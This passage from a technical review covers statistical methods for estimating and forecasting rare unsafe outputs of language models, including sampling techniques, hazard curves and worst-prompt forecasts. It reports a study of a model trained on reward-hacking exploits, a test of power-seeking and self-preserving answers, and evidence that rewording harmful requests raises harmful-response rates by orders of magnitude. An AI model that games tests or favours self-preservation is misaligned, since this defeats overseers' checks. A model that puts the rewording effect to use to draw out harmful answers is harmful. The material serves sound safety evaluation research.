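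About 6% of runs failed at the first step and about 17% failed in all. The first step was roughly nine times as risky as a typical later one. But these figures combine eight models with very different patterns, and a single curve for all of them describes none of them well. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the beginning, while the hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked once early and again late.

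The instructions also mattered more than most other features of the experiment. When the prompt told the agent to act as a child, the odds of failing at any given step were 8.7 times as high as for an adult, and for a senior they were 5.6 times as high. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised the odds by a factor of 1.1. The regression assumes that these effects are the same at every step, so it can't show whether playing a child makes an agent fail early or late.

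Early claims are convenient to measure because a program can detect them without a judge, but an agent that takes a small reward isn't doing anything unsafe. The two studies therefore give little information about how often models cause harm. However, the pattern varied between models even in a game this simple, so a constant hazard is a poor default assumption.

### Constant failure rates in long tasks

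The most detailed debate about constant hazards is about whether agents can complete long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, which would make the time horizon a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

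A constant hazard also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons were shorter, between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal after a reanalysis fitted the data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls with time if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. The fitted values were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord also warned that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under a Weibull curve as under METR's curve, although both fit the data about equally well. Success rates near 50% therefore provide very little evidence about rare failures.

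Other researchers still find roughly constant rates. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three kinds of curves across 36 combinations of model and task, using 10,664 runs. In 28 combinations, the best fit was geometric decay, which a constant failure rate per step would produce. In the other eight, success dropped around a critical length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. The type of task affected the decline almost as much as the model did.

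Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't determine whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within a task. METR's curve has the form $S(t)=1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $\beta$ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce this curve, as with the mixture of conversations above. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty and each has a Weibull curve with shape parameter $k$, the mixture can produce METR's curve for any $k$ of at least $\beta$. A pooled curve with $\beta=0.8$ is therefore compatible with all three patterns.

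Repeated runs of the same task help show how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises with $k=2$, two one-hour runs are equivalent to a single run of only 1.4 hours. Zhao reports that when another group used repeated runs on METR's data to correct for differences between tasks, it estimated values of $k$ above 1, indicating a rising hazard instead of a falling one.

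Even this result depends on the first steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a second experiment, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain most of the difference.

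Errors also accumulated faster later in a run. If the second 24 steps had been no riskier than the first, at least half of the long runs should have been correct throughout, but almost none were. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same two effects on problems of 48 and 96 steps. These are arithmetic mistakes, so the sizes of these effects may be different for unsafe actions. But if unsafe actions follow the same pattern, 20-step tests could underestimate the hazard even in the first 20 steps of a 200-step task.

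## Estimating rates too small to count for a single prompt

Estimating hazards and survival curves requires observed escapes, and a prompt that produces one unsafe response in a million yields very few. An evaluator can extrapolate from a fitted barrier, but in the two-route example that forecast was 30 times too low. The alternative is to estimate the probability directly, by sampling more heavily from texts that are likely to fail and then correcting for the oversampling. Most methods that do this don't require assumptions about barriers or constant hazards, but their estimates can still be badly wrong, often while looking precise.

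### How far plain sampling goes

The simplest estimate is the fraction of unsafe responses among $n$ independent samples. If the true risk is $p$, the relative standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

or one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Ten expected failures give an error of 32%, and a hundred give 10%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about $10^{11}$ responses.

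If all $n$ responses to a prompt are safe, the risk of an unsafe response could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. At that risk, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-3/n)^n\approx e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 safe responses, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about three million. The bound applies to a prompt chosen before testing. If 100 prompts each have a risk of 1 in 1,000, about five of them would produce 3,000 safe responses by chance.

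Three million responses of 500 tokens come to 1.5 billion tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about $10^{15}$ tokens a month for Google's Gemini, so the test would equal about four seconds of that traffic. A large developer can run this test for a few important prompts. For a rate of one in a billion, the same test on a single prompt equals about an hour of that traffic, and a judge has to read every response.

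Even a modest number of repeats can change how safe a model looks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the share of its 313 harmful queries that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples per query |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
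| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts queries and doesn't measure how often each one fails. A query with a risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included. False alarms could also inflate the count, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would by itself add 63% of the queries to the column. The judge's false alarm rate on Olmo's responses must have been lower than that, and was at most about 2 in 100,000 if the false alarms were spread evenly over the queries. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses would explain only a small part of the 74%.

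### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling comes from molecular simulation, where researchers introduced it in 1996 to study how proteins bind. Liu and colleagues adapted it to text. The evaluator generates $N$ responses in parallel, called walkers, and gives each a weight of $1/N$. The method then repeats three steps:

1. **Propagate.** Let the model extend every walker to the next checkpoint, perhaps 20 tokens later. The weights stay the same.
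2. **Bin.** Group the partial texts by a reaction coordinate, such as a hostility score.
3. **Resample.** Decide how many walkers each bin should have. Fill the places by drawing from the bin's current walkers in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the new walkers.

After the last checkpoint, the walkers run to the end without further resampling. The estimate is the total weight of the unsafe ones.

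Suppose there are eight walkers, each with a weight of 1/8. At the first checkpoint, seven are calm and one is tense. The evaluator wants four walkers in each bin, so she splits the tense walker into four copies with a weight of 1/32 each, and four draws from the calm walkers share the remaining weight of 7/8. At the second checkpoint, one of the tense copies has turned hostile. The evaluator splits it into four copies with a weight of 1/128 each and reduces the other seven walkers to four. One of the hostile copies ends in unsafe text, so the estimate is 1/128, or about 0.8%. With eight plain samples, the smallest estimate above zero would have been 1/8, or 12.5%.

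The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability. A walker with weight $w$ in a bin with total weight $W$ has a chance of $w/W$ in each of the bin's $n$ draws, and each copy gets a weight of $W/n$. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore

$$n\times\frac{w}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

The sum of each walker's weight times its committor equals the probability of an unsafe response at the start of the run and the estimate at the end. Resampling leaves the expected sum unchanged because it preserves every walker's expected weight. Propagation also leaves it unchanged because a text's committor is the average committor of its continuations. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true probability of an unsafe response.

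Nothing in this argument depends on how the evaluator chose the bins. They could be random or based on a misleading score, and the average would still be right. The bins matter for the variance, which Liu and colleagues show is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checkpoints}}\;\sum_{b}\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b+V_b).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that a text falls in bin $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the share of walkers that the bin receives. $V_b$ measures how much the committor varies among texts in the same bin, and $U_b$ measures how much it typically changes by the next checkpoint. At the start, all walkers are in one bin and $V$ is zero. Binning by the exact committor, with very narrow bins, would eliminate $V_b$ but not $U_b$, because the next few tokens are still random.

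A good coordinate can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a text has a 1 in 10 chance of turning tense in its first third, a tense text has a 1 in 10 chance of turning hostile in the second, and a hostile text has a 1 in 10 chance of turning unsafe in the last. If this is the only route to unsafe text, the risk is 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 plain samples, the relative error is 100%. With 1,000 walkers split equally among the occupied bins, about 33 end in unsafe text and the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18,500 responses to reach the same error.

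### How much the bins helped

Liu and colleagues' results with real models are more modest. They had a small story-writing model continue a tale about a strange cabinet, where the probability of a toxic continuation is about $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Each run used 14,336 samples. The more successful coordinates grouped early texts by the network's internal activations and switched to the judge's score at the eighth checkpoint.

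| Bins | Efficiency relative to plain sampling | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations, averaged over tokens, then judge | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations, then judge | 2.02 | 5.9% |
| Layer 3 activations at the latest token, then judge | 1.01 | 8.8% |
| Judge's score throughout | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| Random | 0.18 | 91.2% |

Efficiency here means the number of plain samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number used. The judge alone did worse than plain sampling because it scores nearly all short openings as harmless. Early resampling then discards some dangerous openings and copies others without a good basis.

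Plain sampling with this budget would return zero in about 84% of runs, so the best coordinates prevented most of these zeros even though they only doubled the efficiency. But the standard deviation of a single run was still 1.6 times the probability being measured. Because the average depends so much on a few high estimates, most runs probably come out too low.

The reference value isn't very precise either. It corresponds to 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues report that their two best coordinates came within 1% and 4% of the reference, but such close agreement must be partly luck. They also tried many coordinates, so the best ones may have benefited from chance.

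They ran a second test on chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 samples per run. The table compares the Llama-3.1-8B results, from five runs each, with the standard deviation that plain sampling should have for the same number of samples.

| Type of harmful request | Reference probability | Weighted ensemble, mean ± spread | Expected spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
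| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.16% |

The method has no visible advantage for the first two events. It is of little use when a thousand plain samples would contain 26 failures. It does help with the rarest event, although five runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

Weighted ensemble samples can also be rescored when the definition of harm changes, because all the text comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for the rhinoceros story, samples collected under the original, higher threshold gave estimates of 28 to 33 in 100,000, depending on the coordinate, against a reference value of 29. Two methods that had altered the model to produce the original event gave estimates of only 11 and 12 in 100,000, because they had rarely sampled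 the texts that the lower threshold added.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the model that writes the text. The evaluator samples from a proposal, which here is a version of the model made more likely to fail, and gives each response a weight to correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of response $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ is its probability under the proposal, then

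$$P(\text{unsafe})=\sum_{x\ \text{unsafe}}p(x)=\sum_{x\ \text{unsafe}}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The estimate is the sum of $p(x)/q(x)$ over the unsafe samples, divided by the total number of samples. For example, if the proposal makes every unsafe response 5,000 times more likely, each unsafe sample has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 samples are unsafe, the weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The relative error is about 4.5%, and plain sampling would need about five million responses to match it.

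Every unsafe response that the original model can write must have a nonzero probability under the proposal, or the estimate leaves it out. Top-p sampling in the proposal can violate this condition without any warning. One remedy in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is to mix some of the original model's token probabilities into the proposal at every step.

That paper reports matching the accuracy of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per query. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, those samples contain one failure on average, so the reference value has an error of about 100%. The comparison also excludes queries with no failures in the reference, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average near this limit. The method may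 well work for rarer events, and the paper gives an estimate as low as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one query, but 10,000 samples are too few to check such estimates.

The method worked less well for Liu and colleagues. In the cabinet story, they found a standard deviation that corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.6, which is worse than plain sampling. On requests for illegal goods, their version overestimated the probability by 129%, and a single response had nearly all the weight. They may have tuned it less carefully than their own method, so these results don't settle how well it can work, but they do show that the gain depends heavily on the proposal.

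### Why weights collapse

A proposal can fail often and still be a poor one. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first part depends on $r$, the share of the proposal's responses that are unsafe. The second depends on $\chi^2$, which measures how differently the proposal and the original model distribute probability among unsafe responses. $\chi^2$ is zero only if the proposal makes every unsafe response more likely by the same factor.

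Long responses make this difficult because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights over 500 tokens vary so much that 500 unsafe samples are equivalent to only about three equally weighted ones, a number called the effective sample size. If the standard deviation per token is 0.2, even a billion samples are equivalent to only about two.

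An evaluator can see that weights have collapsed if one sample dominates the total, but a route that the proposal misses altogether is harder to notice. A reader gives an example in a comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026), a forum post about a related method. In it, a model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon".

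Suppose the less safe version says "numbskull" in half its responses and "buffoon" in one of every ten million. In 500 samples, about 250 contain "numbskull", each with a weight of two in a million. The estimate is therefore one in a million, with an apparent error of 4.5%, but the true probability is 11 in a million. The effective sample size looks perfect because all the observed weights are equal. About one in 20,000 sets of 500 samples includes a "buffoon", which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 20%. The method is unbiased only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

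The average weight of all samples, safe and unsafe, should be 1, and checking this catches many errors. But it wouldn't catch this one, because the missing route accounts for only 0.001% of the total. As Yang and colleagues note, we can't establish from the observed weights that the proposal covers routes nobody has observed.

Something similar happened when the research group EleutherAI studied reward hacking, in which a model passes an automatic test by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task. In *reward hacking indicators*, its researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on such exploits and estimated how often it used them at successive stages of training. For their proposal, they started the model's reasoning with text that led toward an exploit.

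| Training checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 0.029% |
| 15 | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last isn't a valid probability. The researchers found the cause of the early failures by examining the model's reasoning. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of the exploits didn't mention cheating or bypassing anything, so the model had apparently stumbled on them while trying to solve the problem. The proposal made deliberate exploits more common but missed these accidental ones.

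The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first three checkpoints used, the trend separated the types of exploit that later became common from those that didn't. But this was an easy test because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other material.

### Training a better proposal

Yang and colleagues train the proposal to produce the event while penalizing it for diverging from the original model at each token. They adjust the penalty during training based on how unequal the weights are. The training needs no examples of the rare event, but it needs a signal that rises as the event gets closer.

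The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples were typically enough for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling took over 800 times as much computing as the method, even when the method's training was included.

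The gains were smaller when several words had to appear. At best, the method used 1/35 as much computation as plain sampling for words in a fixed order and 1/11 as much for words in any order. Training also isn't worthwhile for more common events. For ordered words, the method used slightly less computation than plain sampling at a probability of 3 in 100,000, but more than twice as much at 1 in 10,000.

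In these tests, the training signal was close to ideal because the probability of the target word was available at every step. No comparable signal exists for an event like "the agent deletes important data". Yang and colleagues suggest training on a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command, and report that errors grow as the condition becomes broader. Their accuracy measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates, but it counts an estimate of zero as an infinite error. This is sensible for safety, since zero is the most reassuring estimate even though it is the least informative.

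The way they obtained reference values is useful in its own right. To find the probability that a token $v$ appears in a text, they sample ordinary responses and add up

$$\sum_t p(v\mid y_{<t})\quad\text{over all steps before } v \text{ first appears},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$. This is the sum of the hazards along the response, and its average over many responses is exactly the probability of the event. Every response contributes something, even if the token never appears. The reference values for the rarest events had relative errors of only about 1%.

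The same calculation works whenever a single token decides the outcome. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, the agent picked a labeled option before acting. An evaluator can record the probability of the harmful label at each decision instead of waiting for the model to choose it. If that probability is one in a million, the decision adds one in a million to the total, whichever option the model picks. This doesn't help if nearly all the risk comes from unusual contexts that rarely appear in the sample.

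### Levels and twists

Engineers often estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this procedure, called multilevel splitting. The evaluator chooses a series of increasingly severe events and estimates how often a sample that has reached one level also reaches the next. If there are six levels and the probability of reaching each is 1 in 10, the overall probability is one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models whose internals are hidden. The method doesn't work if the score used to measure severity doesn't rise before the failure, as when a single token makes a safe response unsafe.

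*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) replaces fixed levels with a learned function, called a twist, that estimates how promising a partial text is. The sampler copies promising texts, drops others, and corrects the weights. The ideal twist for a yes-or-no event is proportional to the committor. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare-event simulation, notes that any positive twist keeps the estimator unbiased. A poor choice of bins in weighted ensemble sampling doesn't bias the result either.

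Learning a twist for an unsafe event usually requires examples of the event, which are hard to find when it is rare. In Liu and colleagues' test on illegal goods, twisted sampling returned zero in all five runs, although the true probability was about 0.25%. Plain sampling with the same budget would find two or three failures per run. Someone who saw only the five zeros might take them as strong evidence of safety.

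*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, an August 2026 preprint by four of the same researchers, combines twists with levels. Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that bias generation toward the event and then reweight. Levels could make a twist easier to learn, because moderately bad texts are easier to find than the worst ones, but they wouldn't help in detecting a kind of failure that looks nothing like those moderate examples.

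### Exponentially tilted sampling

Dorman and colleagues change the probabilities of whole responses according to a score $\phi(x)$, such as toxicity. In the tilted distribution, a response has a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{b\phi(x)},$$

where a larger $b$ favors higher scores. At $b=0$ this is the original model. No model writes text with these probabilities directly, so the evaluator gets them by editing. Start with any response, cut it at a random token, and let the original model write a new ending. If the new text has a higher score, keep it. If the score is lower by $d$, keep the new text with probability $e^{-bd}$ and otherwise go back to the old one. For responses of fixed length, a long enough chain of such edits visits each text with the right frequency.

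The evaluator runs chains at several values of $b$ and recovers the original probabilities by giving high-scoring texts correspondingly lower weights. Each tilted distribution has an unknown normalizing constant, and the method solves for all the constants together using the overlap between chains.

This method needs only the model's text and a way to continue a partial response, so it could work through a commercial service that allows this. But the score has to rise gradually. If it is 1 for unsafe text and 0 for everything else, the chain always accepts an edit from one safe text to another, so until it reaches a failure it has no more guidance than plain sampling.

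Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. They looked for unusually hard-to-read text, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million tokens per method, tilted sampling reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the extreme texts were repetition loops, including one in which the syllables of a character's name, "Trurururu", come to dominate the story.

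Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference for the rarest texts, so they checked whether the chains agreed with one another and whether longer chains changed the answer. Doubling the chain length changed some of the smallest probabilities by nearly their full value. They concluded that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Chains can agree because they have all missed the same failures. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, giving it 38% more computing than their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no cases of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Each edit keeps the beginning of the previous text, so a chain has trouble reaching failures that start in a completely different way.

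### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of two models instead of reweighting samples. If $z$ is the logit of a token in the original model and $z'$ is its logit in a less safe version, the mixed model uses

$$\alpha z+(1-\alpha)z'.$$

Failures are common at $\alpha=0$, and $\alpha=1$ gives the original model. The researchers measure the failure rate at intermediate values, plot its logarithm against $\alpha$, and extend a straight line to $\alpha=1$. This resembles an Arrhenius plot, with the mixing parameter $\alpha$ in place of inverse temperature. When a failure depends on one token with one safe rival, the log odds are linear in $\alpha$. For longer responses, the straight line is an empirical pattern.

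They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B by predicting which harmful prompts that had produced no failures in 100 responses would produce at least one in 100,000. The extrapolation ranked the prompts as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times more responses, and better than importance sampling from the less safe version. But a good ranking doesn't require accurate probabilities, since the ranking would be the same if every forecast were 20 times too low.

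The two insults also show how the straight line can mislead. Mixing the models makes "numbskull" rise from one in a million to about half of all responses, while "buffoon" becomes even rarer. The measured rates follow "numbskull", so the forecast is one in a million, which is 11 times too low. The curve bends only near $\alpha=0.9$, where both insults have probabilities below 1 in 100,000, so a method designed to avoid measuring such small rates won't detect the bend.

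### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Rarest events tested | How to check the result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Text only | About 1 in 100,000, with a million samples | Exact confidence interval | No failures to count |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuing partial texts; internal activations for the best bins | About 1 in 100,000 | Repeat whole runs; plain samples | Dangerous openings land in the wrong bin |
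| Importance sampling | Token probabilities and a version more likely to fail | About 1 in 100,000 | Size of weights; a second proposal | Missed routes, collapsed weights |
| Importance sampling with a trained proposal | Model weights and a training signal | One in a billion, for known words | Exact token probabilities, for simple events | A training signal that ignores some routes |
| Twisted sampling | Token probabilities and a learned twist | About 1 in 100,000 | Repeat whole runs; plain samples | A confident zero |
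| Tilted sampling | Continuing partial texts; a gradual score | No cases found below 1 in 100,000 in a test with known answers | Longer and separate chains | All chains miss the same failures |
| Extrapolation between models | Logits of both versions | About 1 in 100,000, ranking only | Plain samples at $\alpha=1$ | A second route hidden by the first |

Observing zero failures in $n$ plain samples gives an upper bound of $3/n$ on the failure rate. The same result among $n$ walkers or proposal samples gives no such bound, because the walkers share ancestors and the proposal may rarely produce the relevant texts. An evaluator who wants a guarantee therefore has to use part of the budget for plain samples, and the number of those samples determines how tight the bound is.

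An evaluator can also check a proposal against known failures, which can be unsafe responses from any source, such as plain samples, a different proposal or user reports. The evaluator calculates how likely each response is under the original model and under the proposal. If some are less likely under the proposal than under the original model, the proposal is missing a route to unsafe responses. In EleutherAI's experiment, the accidental exploits found by plain sampling would have revealed the problem. The tree search described earlier can also show that an estimate is too low, because its lower bound is valid even if the search went badly.

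## Moving from single prompts to a whole deployment

The methods in the previous section estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. A deployed model answers millions of different prompts a day, so whether a response turns unsafe depends on which prompt a user sends as well as on which tokens the sampler draws. Escape rate theory covers only the sampling, but the mix of prompts can affect the risk far more than anything that happens within a single response.

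### Many prompts or many samples

Suppose two systems both give unsafe responses at an average rate of one in a million. In the even system, every prompt has that risk. In the patchy system, one prompt in 100,000 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail. An evaluator can sample a million responses and has to decide how many prompts to spread them over. The table gives the probability that the test finds no unsafe responses.

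| Test | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses each | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 prompts, 100 responses each | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 prompts, 10 responses each | 37% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 prompts, 1 response each | 37% | 37% |

The patchy system's dangerous prompts almost never appear in a sample of 1,000, but both systems would produce the same number of unsafe responses in deployment.

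If $p$ is the risk of a randomly chosen prompt, and the evaluator draws $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimated average risk $\hat r$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{m}\right].$$

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the term divided by $m$. For the patchy system with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, the standard error is ten times the rate, and 99% of the variance comes from differences between prompts.

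A small share of prompts can also carry much of the risk when barriers vary smoothly. Suppose each prompt has a risk of $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and the barriers $\Delta$ follow a bell curve with a mean of 15.8 and a standard deviation of 2. At a temperature of 1, the median prompt has a risk of about one in seven million. The average risk is one in a million, and half of it comes from the 2.3% of prompts with barriers below 11.8. An Arrhenius plot of the average rate also has a slope of $-11.8$ at this temperature. Extending a straight line with that slope to a temperature of 0.5 gives a forecast of $8\times10^{-12}$. The true rate is about seven times higher, because cooling shifts the remaining risk toward prompts with even lower barriers.

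### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

If a few prompts carry most of the risk, an evaluator needs to know how dangerous the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate this from a small test in four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior.
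2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=b-k\psi$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. For a deployment of $n$ prompts, find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n=(\ln n+b)/k$, and convert it back to a probability.

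The straight line means that $-\ln p$ for the worst of $n$ prompts shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts should elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

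The line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail becomes a straight line on this plot. They justify this by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but they did not check for each forecast whether one of the other two types would fit better.

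Their main test used 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each, and the researchers tried to use samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the results of larger sets. The table compares their method's errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Bell curve |
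|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output from 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, highlights forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

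In most of these tests, the behavior was one fixed sentence of instructions, whose probability a model can compute in a single pass. A harmful answer can take many other forms, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that reused the highest probability in the test set. When the worst test prompt had a probability below 50% and the worst deployment prompt had one above 50%, the method predicted the increase past 50% in 75% of cases. However, these forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, and 100 responses per prompt are too few to distinguish a risk of one in a million from zero.

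A third test measured whether a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The average error in forecasting the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had raised the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

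Fitting only ten points also makes the slope uncertain, typically by 30% or more. In the example above, a 30% error in the exponent $1/k$ could move the forecast for the worst of a million prompts from 6.5% to as low as 2% or as high as 15%. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

### What rewording a prompt does

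Forecasts like these require an estimate for each prompt, but a prompt's risk can depend heavily on its exact wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment in which Grok-3, a model from xAI, reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Grok-3 was asked only to paraphrase the requests, not to circumvent safety training. Rewording a request often changed its risk, as estimated by importance sampling, by several orders of magnitude.

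For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was $1.3\times10^{-7}$. Rewording the request to ask for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances" raised the estimate to 28%. At a temperature of 1, this increase is equivalent to lowering a barrier by 14.6. For Phi-4, the riskiest rewording of the same original request raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

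The highest of 25 noisy risk estimates tends to be too high, so the experiment included a check with plain sampling. The check drew 100 responses to each version of 100 requests and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, although some rewordings also change the tone or drop details. An evaluator who measures the risk of one wording precisely may still know very little about the risk of the same question when it is worded differently.

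The same work shows that estimates for many prompts can predict the risk of new ones. It split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

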